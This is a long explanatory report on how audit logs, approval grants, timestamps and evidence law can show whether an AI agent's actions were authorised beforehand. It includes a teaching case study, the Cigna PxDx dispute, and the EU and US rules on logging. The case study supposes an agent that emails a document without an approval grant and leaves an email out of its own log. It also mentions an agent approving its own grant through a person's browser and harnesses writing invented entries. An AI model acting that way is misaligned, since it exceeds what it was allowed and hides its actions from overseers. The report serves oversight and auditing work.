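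People at small companies wrote several of these drafts. Munoz works for Keel API, Sharif for CyberSecAI, and B for 11 AI Blockchain Developments. B's draft draws on experience with a working authorisation service, which helps explain why it describes failures so specifically, but an author may also want a standard that resembles their company's product. B's draft mentions IETF patent disclosure 7500, which offers royalty-free terms for any patent claims needed to implement the specification. Those terms may not cover an implementation that departs from the specification.

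| Draft | Version | Expiry | What it would record |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | First, August 2026 | 14 February 2027 | Decisions, whether or not an action follows |
| Sharif | Second, August 2026 | 19 February 2027 | Actions and decisions, with a phase label |
| Emirdag | First, April 2026 | 15 October 2026 | Actions and their outcomes |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Second, September 2026 | 11 March 2027 | Requests, actions, delegations and changes of permission |
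| Munoz | Second, July 2026 | 19 January 2027 | Decisions made before an action |
| Bu | Seventh, August 2026 | 18 February 2027 | Nothing itself; it helps people review other drafts |

B and Bu define precedence in nearly the same way, but this isn't independent confirmation because B aligned its wording with Bu's. B also credits people on the same mailing list with several of its other ideas.

### Approval after the fact

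Suppose the agent pays the 450 dollars at 14:02:15 without asking anyone. A manager notices at 16:00, thinks the refund was reasonable and approves it. The approval is genuine, identifies the right refund and has a valid signature. If the shop later produces it as proof that the refund was authorized when the agent made it, that claim will be false even though the document passes every check.

Bu calls this "post-hoc ratification presented as pre-execution authority" and lists it among the cases that a protocol should be able to reject. The claim fails unless independently verified evidence shows that the approval came before the payment. A time written beside the manager's signature isn't enough, because whatever produced it observed only the signature, not the payment. A rule in the shop's protocol that payments must wait for approval isn't enough either, because it describes what the software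 should do, and the approval alone doesn't show that the software did it.

Bu separates several other kinds of evidence for the same reason. A standing permission to refund up to 500 dollars until the end of the year may cover this refund, but it doesn't show that anyone looked at it. An approval for this refund doesn't cover the next one. A log entry that names the manager as responsible shows how somebody attributed the refund afterwards, not that the manager agreed to it beforehand. All of these records may contain the same fingerprint of the refund, which helps an auditor find them, but none can replace another. An earlier version of the guide, *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols* (2026), also warns against the reverse mistake of treating a prior approval as proof of what the agent then did.

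The approver's identity also needs separate evidence. An approval app may sign a statement that it verified its user. Bu would accept this as the manager's approval only if an enrolment record links that user to the manager and the statement refers to this refund.

A late approval still shows who accepted the refund and, with an outside timestamp, by what time. An accurate log would show an unapproved payment at 14:02:15 and an approval at 16:00, and an auditor might well conclude that the shop had a gap in its controls but made no bad refund. To prove that a manager approved first, the shop would need the processor to require the fingerprint of the manager's approval before paying, just as it requires the decision record's fingerprint in the causal route.

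## "A person approves every external email": one claim tested against the records

Proof that a manager approved one refund beforehand settles the question for that refund only, but operators usually make claims about all of their agents' actions. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* examines one such claim, "a person approves every external email", made by a firm whose agent summarises a folder of documents and emails some of those documents to people outside the firm. The records were constructed for teaching, without running an agent, so the case shows how to reason from records but not how often such claims are false.

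### Fixing the claim before reading the records

Nobody can check the firm's claim as written, because it doesn't say what counts as approval, which period it covers or where to find the evidence. The paper calls a claim auditable once it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the obtainable records that would settle the claim (with a named writer for each), and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" fails this test whatever the logs contain. The approach comes from professional assurance work, in which an accountant first asks whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable.

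Policy P-7, version 3, requires every email the agent sends outside the firm with an attachment to fall within a grant, a signed permission from the firm's authorisation server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out. Grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf don't count. One grant may list several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve a batch at once. The claim covers 1 to 31 March 2026, and three records should be enough to show whether it is true.

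| Record | Writer | What it should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Agent log | The agent | The emails the agent reports sending |
| Grant log | The authorisation server | Each grant, who approved it and when |
| Delivery log | The mail gateway | Every external email, with a hash that the gateway computed from each attachment |

The claim is contradicted if the records show that even one of the agent's emails broke P-7. They can show that a grant was missing only if the grant log is complete for the relevant period. The claim is supported if the evidence shows that the records captured every email and that each one complied with P-7. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

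The new claim is narrower than the old one because it leaves out emails without attachments, even though an agent can give away a secret in the body of a message. A customer who has seen only the original claim may not realise that these emails are excluded. Fixing the rule early matters for the same reason as naming a trial's main outcome early. A firm that already knew about an awkward email could choose a definition of approval that the email met.

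### Five states of the evidence

At first the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It lets the agent email any address, although the agent's task involves just one outside lawyer, and it includes an approval step. The configuration shows what the agent could do but not what it did in March, so the auditor can't yet tell whether a person approved every external email.

Next, the auditor compares the three logs for email tx-19. According to the grant log, a user named Alvarez approved grant g-5531 at 10:02:11 on 4 March. The agent's entry, timed 10:02:14, names that grant. The gateway delivered the email at 10:02:15 to the approved recipient, and its hash of the attachment matches the one in the grant. This email met P-7, but the claim about March isn't supported until the auditor has matched every other delivery too. The order of events depends on two servers' clocks, so the auditor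 should check that their combined error is well under four seconds.

The third state concerns tx-23, an email with an attachment sent to press@example.net on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from Alvarez in the chat interface at 15:40:05, but no grant. The gateway delivered the email, and the hashes match. The grant log is complete for the period when someone could have issued a grant, and it has none covering this email. The records therefore contradict the March claim.

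For tx-31, the agent's log lists no grant and lacks the identifier that would link the email to entries in the other logs. The server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration. A grant may have existed, so this email is undecidable, and reporting a violation would be a mistake. The paper recommends reporting the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

In the last state, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it verifies. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account, and the server has no grant matching the fourth. The agent may have sent that email by a route its log didn't cover, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. The valid signatures don't settle which of these happened, and no outsider holds a checkpoint of the log. The fourth email is undecidable until another record,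 such as the gateway's note of which program connected to it, shows who sent it.

### Why the grant outweighs the click

Alvarez apparently did click to confirm tx-23, but the agent's own interface wrote that confirmation, so the only evidence for the click comes from the party under audit. The confirmation contains only a name and a time. The recipient and attachment appear elsewhere in the same entry, but nothing outside the agent's log connects them with the click. Alvarez may have seen a different address or been confirming the summary rather than the email.

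The authorisation server writes the grant, and the agent can't alter it. The grant also identifies what the person approved. If the agent swaps the attachment afterwards, the gateway computes a different hash and the grant no longer covers the email. Janus at first lacked this kind of protection.

An IETF working group's draft on agent identity, known as AIMS, similarly states that confirmations of this kind "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be tied to a grant. But its minimum list of audit fields includes the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A firm could log every field on that list and still be unable to show that the approval covered this email.

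Despite the verdict, Alvarez may have wanted to send the email, and a person may well have approved it in the everyday sense of the firm's original sentence. The requirement for a grant comes from P-7, so an auditor should report that the records contradict the rewritten claim, and be careful about saying they contradict the original.

### If someone signs the grant after sending

This hypothetical adds a late grant to the published case, which has none. At 16:30 on 6 March, someone notices that tx-23 has no grant, and Alvarez approves one that names press@example.net and the correct hash. As with the manager's late approval of a refund, every detail matches except the order. P-7 requires approval before sending, so the records still contradict the claim.

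This relies on the server recording the true approval time. If the team that runs the server can enter a time by hand, the team could enter 15:39, and an auditor could not tell the late grant from a real prior approval. Brandes (2026) argues more generally in *Record Sufficiency* that a record written later may be accurate, but a reader can't distinguish it from a rationalisation. Brandes's format for decision records has separate fields for when the decision was issued and when it was recorded, and software checks the gap between them. Brandes acknowledges that a false record passes every such check.

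An outside checkpoint of the grant log from 16:00 would expose the false time. It would be better for the gateway to check for a grant before it delivers anything, as the paper recommends. Then tx-23 would never have left the firm. A single-use value could also tie each grant to its delivery.

### Two worlds with the same log

The paper proves that better signatures could not have made the agent's log sufficient for the fourth email. It defines a world as one possible history of the period, including its records. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

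In world 1, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. In world 2, it also sends *c* without a grant and leaves it out of its log. The auditor reads only the agent's log *L*, which is the same in both worlds:

$$L_1 = L_2 = (a, b)$$

The rule *V* must therefore give the same verdict in both, since it has nothing else to go on:

$$V(L_1) = V(L_2)$$

"Supported" would be wrong in world 2, and "contradicted" would be wrong in world 1. The only sound verdict is "undecidable".

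Signatures, hash chains and anchors don't change this, because they depend only on the entries that the agent's team supplies. Lodging each entry with a custodian before sending the email helps only if something blocks emails that have no receipt. Otherwise, *c* could still be sent without an entry.

The gateway's records can distinguish the worlds because they include *c* in world 2. The entry shows that the email went out but not whether the email had a grant, so the auditor also needs the grant log. If that log is complete and has no grant for *c*, the two records together contradict the claim.

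The same argument applies to approvals. Suppose the independent records show that Alvarez approved an email but not which recipient the approval covered. All the records could be the same if Alvarez had approved a different recipient. So if the policy requires approval of the recipient, no sound rule can return "supported".

### What happens if the assumptions fail

The proof assumes only that the agent's team can leave something out. If the team can also cheat in other ways, the claim is harder to support because there are more possible worlds to rule out. But the firmer verdicts, on tx-19 and tx-23, rely on more generous assumptions.

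One assumption is that the agent and its team never record an action that didn't happen. Dai and colleagues showed that a harness can write invented entries. If the agent's entry for tx-23 might be invented, the gateway still proves that someone sent the email, but it may have been a person using the agent's account. The verdict would then become undecidable. An auditor would probably still accept the entry, since few teams would invent evidence against themselves.

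The model also assumes that the independent writers are accurate and beyond the control of the agent's team. Here, other teams at the same firm run the server and the gateway, so a director in charge of all three teams could have a grant added or a delivery deleted. The recipient's mail server would be a more independent source, if its owner cooperated.

Another assumption is that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's holder. An agent that could control Alvarez's browser might approve its own grant, and the records would look exactly like those for tx-19. Requiring approval on a separate device would make this harder.

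Finally, the verdict on tx-23 requires a complete grant log. If an hour of the log were missing without anyone knowing, the auditor would report a violation when the right verdict was undecidable. The records can also support the whole claim only if no email can bypass the gateway, for example through a private webmail account. According to the paper, its conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and the method has not been tested. It suggests a test in which researchers plant known violations, delete some of the records and count how often auditors reach the right verdict.

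### Why one exception is enough

Let *E* be the agent's external emails with attachments in March and *G* the approved grants. The claim is

$$\forall e \in E \;\; \exists g \in G : \; g \text{ covers } e \text{ and someone approved } g \text{ before } e$$

To refute the claim, an auditor needs one genuine email and a complete list of the approvals granted. To confirm it, the auditor also needs a complete list of emails. The agent's log can't provide that second list, so it can't confirm the claim. It can still help refute the claim by providing the one email, because an entry that counts against its writer works as an admission.

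If the gateway lists 300 deliveries and 299 have valid grants, a remaining email like tx-23 contradicts the claim, while one like tx-31 leaves it undecidable. A financial auditor would normally work with samples and tolerate small errors, but the paper leaves both practices aside. A firm with 299 valid grants out of 300 has a fairly good control, but its claim that a person approves every external email is false. It would do better to claim that at least 99% of emails had grants, and to say in advance how it will count the unresolved ones.

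The firm gets a better verdict on the email whose records it lost than on the one whose records it kept, which creates an awkward incentive. The paper leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when the records don't show whether an email was approved. A customer could settle this in the contract by counting any email without a surviving grant as unapproved. That seems fair if both sides agree beforehand, since the firm is the one that can keep backups.

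### Signatures at 1.2 seconds each

Even a complete grant log can't show whether the approver understood what they were approving. A dispute about the US health insurer Cigna shows that an approval may mean little.

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it necessary. Claims that didn't match went to company doctors, who signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal documents recorded more than 300,000 denials over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. A former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took ten seconds. One patient received a signed letter refusing to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. After two appeals, an outside doctor judged the test necessary and Cigna paid.

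According to this account, a named and qualified person approved every denial before Cigna issued it. A log of those signatures could satisfy a policy like P-7, which allows batch approvals, and early custody would only have preserved the signatures more securely. A denial letter doesn't show how long the doctor spent on the decision. ProPublica's figures for individual doctors came from Cigna's monthly scorecards of their output.

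Cigna disputes this account. Cigna (2023) describes PxDx as software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and points out that it runs only after treatment, so it doesn't stop anyone from getting care. In a longer reply, Cigna says the system covers about 50 low-cost procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, while medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match. These figures are compatible with ProPublica's, since 300,000 denials would be 6% of five million claims. But Cigna doesn't say in the reply how long the directors spend on each review.

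Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd had to take most of their allegations as true in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025). On that basis, the judge found that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm. Cigna argued that its doctors made the decisions, as its insurance plans required. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) reports the judge's reply that the plans did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The ruling let part of the case continue, but it did not establish what Cigna's doctors did.

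Three of the six plaintiffs could not pursue their claims about PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that these three patients' claims had no such letters. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx but offered no evidence, so the judge accepted Cigna's account. An auditor might have said the question couldn't be answered, because a missing letter in Cigna's own files is weak evidence that PxDx wasn't involved. But a court has to decide, and the burden of proof determines who loses when the records don't settle the question. The judge also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because, as Courthouse News reported, the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

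In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied the allegation about 1.2-second reviews but admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. The *Stipulation of Dismissal of Plaintiff Abdulhussein Abbas* (2026), filed on 12 August, left two named plaintiffs, who hope to represent a larger class. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, both sides asked to schedule the arguments about certifying that class from 29 October 2026 to 15 March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. A second class action about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

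*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* favours batch grants over a separate click for every email, because constant requests may lead people to approve without thinking. ProPublica's account suggests that large batches can have the same effect, though a grant to send three documents to one lawyer is very different from a batch of hundreds of insurance claims. The firm could have its authorisation server record whether Alvarez opened each attachment and for how long. Approving a 40-page document after one second would refute a claim that Alvarez had read it, but keeping it open for ten minutes wouldn't prove the claim. The firm could learn more by occasionally including a request that Alvarez ought to refuse and checking whether Alvarez refuses it.

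## What European and American law say about when a record is made

A firm and its customer can agree in a contract what a missing approval means. If they haven't, it depends on the law, which has separate rules for whether an operator must keep a log, whether a court will consider it, and how much it proves. An operator can keep every log that European law requires and still be unable to show that a decision came before its action. Courts also decide many cases using records that nobody had a duty to keep.

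### Logging duties in the AI Act

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including hiring, border control and judging creditworthiness. AI can also be high-risk if it is part of a product covered by the laws in Annex I, such as a lift or a medical device. The shop's refund agent probably falls under neither annex. Arslan's lending agent would fall under Annex III if it assessed real people.

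Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help people spot risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, notice substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

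It also does not specify when the system must write an entry. If a bank's system refuses a loan at 14:02:15, the software could log the refusal before it tells the applicant, a second afterwards or in a batch at midnight, and all of these would be automatic recording. An entry that an employee types that evening would not be automatic, but an outsider might be unable to tell it from one that was.

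The article doesn't mention signatures, hash chains or outside custody either, although some technical proposals read more into it. For example, *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) lists tamper-evident storage among the article's requirements, but the article doesn't require it. Article 15 does require high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use or outputs. A regulator might conclude that logs need similar protection, but that would protect them only from intruders and not from the operator.

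Under Article 19, the provider (the company that develops the system) must keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Each duty covers only the logs that party controls, and other laws, especially data protection law, can change the period. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. Regulators can ask to see a provider's logs, but neither party has to file a copy with anyone beforehand. If an applicant complains eight months after a refusal, the bank may have lawfully deleted the log, unless financial law or the system's purpose called for a longer period.

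The Act comes closest to a rule about order in its rules on remote biometric identification, such as cameras that compare faces in a station with a watch list. Article 14(5) forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Article 12(3) requires the log to contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who checked it. It doesn't require the time of their check. If guards stop a traveller at 14:02:15, a log could contain every item on that list without showing whether the two people confirmed the match before the stop or an hour later. A sensible developer would record the time anyway, since the deployer may have to show that it followed Article 14(5).

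### Later dates and unfinished standards

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. On 24 July 2026, the EU published the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed both dates. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain all of the logging articles.

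Lawmakers said one reason for the delay was that technical standards were running late. They also want to let the European Commission limit particular requirements for Annex I products if other EU law already gives equivalent protection, so the logging duty may be narrower for some products.

Two of the expected standards concern logging. In July 2026, Kamimura listed ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems, as a draft international standard (DIS). ISO's short public summary describes common logging capabilities and a way of organising information about events, but contains no rule about whether to make the record before or after the action. The draft European standard, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Its published title does not indicate how it treats timing.

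The European standard could have more legal effect. If the Commission accepts it and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal, a system built to the standard will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A standard that required a stored record before each action would therefore be a strong incentive to build systems that way. But the presumption would apply only to the system's design, so a bank with a conforming system would still have to persuade a court that a particular entry was true.

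### What a qualified timestamp establishes

The EU covers timestamps in a separate 2014 law, the eIDAS Regulation. It defines an electronic timestamp as data that binds other data to a particular time, as evidence that the other data existed then. That time corresponds to T in the refund example, the latest time at which the record could have been made.

Under Article 41, a court may not reject a timestamp merely because it is electronic or comes from an ordinary provider. A timestamp from any RFC 3161 authority can therefore be evidence, but the party relying on it may have to prove that the authority's clock and procedures were sound. A *qualified* timestamp comes from a provider that a national supervisor has approved, and it must use an accurate time source linked to Coordinated Universal Time. A court must presume that the time it states is accurate and that the data has not changed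 since, so the other side has to produce evidence against it.

Suppose the bank's system writes a record of the 14:02:15 refusal and the bank gets a qualified timestamp for that day's log at 15:00. The court will presume that the log existed at 15:00 in its present form. The presumption doesn't cover the truth of a line in the log that reads "decided at 14:02:11", because the provider received only a fingerprint of the log. The bank could have written that line at 14:50, left out another refusal, or recorded an income figure that the applicant never gave. The presumption would be much more useful if the bank had stamped the record at 14:02:12, but the bank would still need reliable evidence of when it sent the refusal.

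A 2024 amendment added the qualified electronic ledger, whose records the law presumes to be in accurate chronological order. The presumption doesn't cover the order of the actions themselves, which happen outside the ledger. A payment company could still pay before the bank's decision and record the payment after it, which is the weakness that B found in separately anchored records.

### Mandato and approval with retroactive effect

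Mandato is designed to apply these European instruments to an AI agent. Racioppi plans to have a qualified provider seal and timestamp the checkpoints of its log, and describes ordinary RFC 3161 timestamps as the baseline. The system is still being built, and its performance targets have not been tested by measurement. Sealed checkpoints would give an operator the legal presumption of integrity, but only from each checkpoint onwards. To make it harder to suppress records before they are sealed, Racioppi suggests shorter intervals between checkpoints or a second signer.

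It may be better to timestamp the mandate, Mandato's signed authorisation, than the log. Suppose a manager signs a mandate on 1 March that lets the agent refund up to 500 dollars, and a qualified provider timestamps it that day. A court would presume that the mandate existed before a refund on 3 March, and a three-second difference between clocks would not matter. The shop would still have to show that the manager had not revoked the mandate. Racioppi's plan includes qualified signatures on mandates, which have the same legal effect in the EU as handwritten ones, so the manager could not easily disown the mandate.

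Racioppi also lets a principal (the person or company the agent acts for) approve an action afterwards. The approval becomes a new signed entry, and the old ones stay as they were. This follows the civil law of agency. Under Article 1399 of the Italian Civil Code, someone can ratify a contract that another person made in their name without authority. The ratification is retroactive, but it can't harm third parties' rights.

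On similar reasoning, a manager's approval at 16:00 might make an agent's unauthorised purchase binding from the moment the agent made it. The seller would then be owed payment just as if the manager had authorised the purchase beforehand. But for an auditor testing whether the shop's controls work, it still matters that the agent acted without permission. Bu's objection to presenting late approvals as prior ones is therefore compatible with the law of ratification, provided the record shows the times of both the purchase and the approval.

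Data protection law creates a further problem for any log an operator wants to keep for years. Mandato would store hashes of sensitive values instead of the values, so that the operator could later reveal one value and prove that it matches the stored hash. But the operator would still have to keep that value somewhere, or the hash would be of little use in a dispute.

### "At or near the time" in American courts

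The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 12, but some industries have strict rules. Securities and Exchange Commission Rule 17a-3 requires stockbrokers to write a memorandum of each customer's order, whether or not they carry it out. The memorandum must show when the broker received the order, when they entered it and, where feasible, when it was executed. Regulators can evidently require separate times for an instruction and the resulting action when they think the sequence matters.

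For most AI operators, though, the American rule that deals most directly with timing is Federal Rule of Evidence 803(6), which governs the admissibility of business records. The Federal Rules generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that it is true, because the person who made it may not be in court to be cross-examined. Rule 803(6) makes an exception for business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, "at or near the time" of the event. The business must have kept the record in the course of its regular activity and must make such records as a regular practice. A witness or a written certificate has to establish all this, and the other side can still have the record excluded by showing that its source or the way it was prepared makes it untrustworthy.

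"At or near the time" requires a record to be made promptly. The rule sets no fixed limit in hours, and most records are expected to follow the events they describe. A note that an employee writes at 20:00 about a refund made at 14:02:15 might well be near enough, even though six hours is long enough for the shop to learn that the refund was a mistake. The requirement mainly addresses fading memory, while the trustworthiness condition covers hindsight.

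Whether a record is prompt also depends on which event it describes. A permission stored at 14:02:12 is a prompt record of the decision, but not of the payment. An approval entered at 16:00 is a prompt record of a decision made at 16:00, but it doesn't prove that the payment was approved before it was made.

For computer records, US federal courts usually look at when someone entered the data, not when someone printed them. The Ninth Circuit took this approach in *U-Haul International v. Lumbermens Mutual* (2009). This is sensible, since otherwise hardly any database could be evidence. But the court then needs evidence of when the business entered the data, and the date of an export, or of a signature added during the export, does not establish that.

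### The railway report in *Palmer v. Hoffman*

A prompt, routine record can still be inadmissible if the company made it for the wrong purpose. On Christmas Day 1940, a train hit a car at a level crossing in Massachusetts. Two days later, a railway manager and a state utilities commission official interviewed the train's engineer, who signed a statement but died before the trial. The railway's trustees offered the statement as a business record under an earlier law, and offered to prove that taking such statements was the railway's regular practice.

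In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the railway's accident statement. The Court objected to the statement's purpose, not the two-day delay in making it. It held that the railway's business was running trains, and that accident reports were primarily used "in litigating, not in railroading". If such reports were admitted, it reasoned, any company could get its own account into evidence by "installing a regular system for recording and preserving its version of accidents". The appeals court had described the statement as "dripping with motivations to misrepresent".

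Later courts have read the case as being about motive. In *Lewis v. Baker* (1975), the Second Circuit admitted a railway's reports on an employee's injury, partly because the people who wrote them had not been involved in the accident and were unlikely to be sued over it. Dai and colleagues make a similar argument for an independent writer.

A shop that investigates a bad refund after the customer complains, and writes a report for its lawyers, is in much the same position as the railway. Its routine decision log is in a better position, because the entries predate the complaint and the shop probably uses them to balance its accounts. Operators should perhaps still be careful about describing a log mainly as evidence for future disputes, as Racioppi does. If nobody in the business reads the log, an opponent could compare it with the railway's reports.

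### Entries that no person wrote

The hearsay rule may not apply to much of a decision log. It covers statements by a person, and several federal appeals courts have held that a machine's automatic output isn't such a statement. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit considered a satellite image on which Google Earth had marked a set of coordinates. The marker wasn't hearsay because the program had placed it, though it would have been if a person had placed and labelled it by hand.

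Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, takes a similar view of AI output because nobody can cross-examine an AI process. If a decision-log entry isn't hearsay, the shop doesn't need the business-records exception, so it doesn't have to show that someone made the record at or near the time of the event. The timing may still affect whether the court believes the entry.

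One refund record can contain several kinds of statement, which a court may treat differently if the shop offers them as evidence.

| Entry | Who made the statement | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Payment software recorded 450 dollars paid at 14:02:15 | No person | Not hearsay; the shop has to show that the system records payments accurately |
| "Customer returned the goods", typed by a manager | The manager | Hearsay; needs an exception such as Rule 803(6) |
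| "The parcel never arrived", from the customer's message | The customer | Hearsay if it is meant to prove what happened to the parcel, but not if it only shows what the agent was told |
| "I confirmed the customer's identity", written by the agent | No person | Unsettled, but probably not hearsay |

The agent's own sentence is the most troubling because it reads like testimony, but a court can't cross-examine the agent, as it ordinarily would the author of such a sentence. Yang, He and colleagues found false or unsupported claims in over a third of the reports they checked, so a court would have good reason to want other evidence of the identity check.

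These restrictions apply mainly when the shop offers its own log. If the customer offers the log against the shop, the shop's own statements are not hearsay under the Rules. The customer can therefore use an entry that shows an unauthorised payment more easily than the shop can use an entry in its own favour.

### Certificates and hashes

Before a court considers a record, the party offering it has to show that it is what they claim. Since 2017, parties have often been able to do this with a written certificate instead of a witness. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process that produces an accurate result. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, if a qualified person certifies that a method of digital identification, normally a hash, confirms the copy. The other side must receive notice and a chance to object.

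If the shop copies its log in June for a trial about a March refund, matching hashes show that the copy is identical to the log as it stood in June. They don't show what the log contained in March. The person who signs the certificate may also work for the shop.

The standard for authenticity is fairly low, since the shop needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the record genuine. Furman's committee stresses that a certificate under Rule 902(13) covers authenticity but doesn't guarantee reliability. An opponent can accept that the log came from the shop's system and still argue that the system recorded events wrongly.

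Another rule on authenticity, 901(b)(9), calls for evidence that a process produces an accurate result, and critics complain that this confuses the two questions. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* describes a warning from the committee's reporter that repealing the rule could have unintended consequences for simple machine-made evidence, which includes many entries in a decision log.

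### Proposed Rule 707

The committee has spent three years on a different gap, which concerns AI output offered without an expert. When an expert uses AI to reach an opinion, Rule 702 requires the opinion to rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods. That rule may not apply if a party offers the output without an expert, perhaps through an employee who only pressed the button. Proposed Rule 707 would extend the same requirements to such output.

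The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The public could comment until February 2026. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Commenters disagreed about whether a court should ever accept AI output without an expert to explain it, and some saw no need for a rule yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already using such evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

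In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule to apply only to artificial intelligence, require an expert in all but exceptional cases, and require advance notice. It then decided not to publish the new version, which would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether the rule is needed at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

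Even if it took effect, Rule 707 would apply only to the parts of a decision log that would be expert testimony if a witness gave them. A bank that offers its system's score to prove that an applicant was likely to default would have to show that the scoring was reliable. If the bank offers the same entry only to show that its system refused the loan on 3 March, the rule would probably not apply, because the bank isn't asking the court to accept an expert opinion. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges would also be expected to look at which records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. The note doesn't cover whether the records were made before the actions.

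The committee is also holding a draft rule on deepfakes in reserve, which could cover a log that someone fabricated with generative AI. The customer would first have to produce evidence from which a reasonable person could find fabrication. The shop would then have to show that the log was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. The draft would not apply to a false log that a manager typed by hand. The committee saw no urgency, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey reported dealing with deepfake issues.

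### Logs that no longer exist

Once a court admits a log, the judge or jury decides how much of it to believe. American law has no equivalent of the presumption that eIDAS gives a qualified timestamp, so the shop would normally have to explain how its timestamps work and why an outside party's clock can be trusted.

A missing log can also count against its owner. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. If it fails to do so and the records can't be recovered or replaced, the court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The court can presume the lost records were unfavourable only if it finds that the party meant to deprive the other side of them.

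This rule partly corrects the incentive to lose records in the case of the lost grant log, where the firm got a better verdict on the email whose records it had lost. A firm that wiped the log after receiving a complaint would risk that presumption, but one that lost it in an ordinary storage migration before anyone had complained would probably face no penalty. The rule also does not help a customer whose refund the shop's agent never logged, because it applies only to records that once existed.
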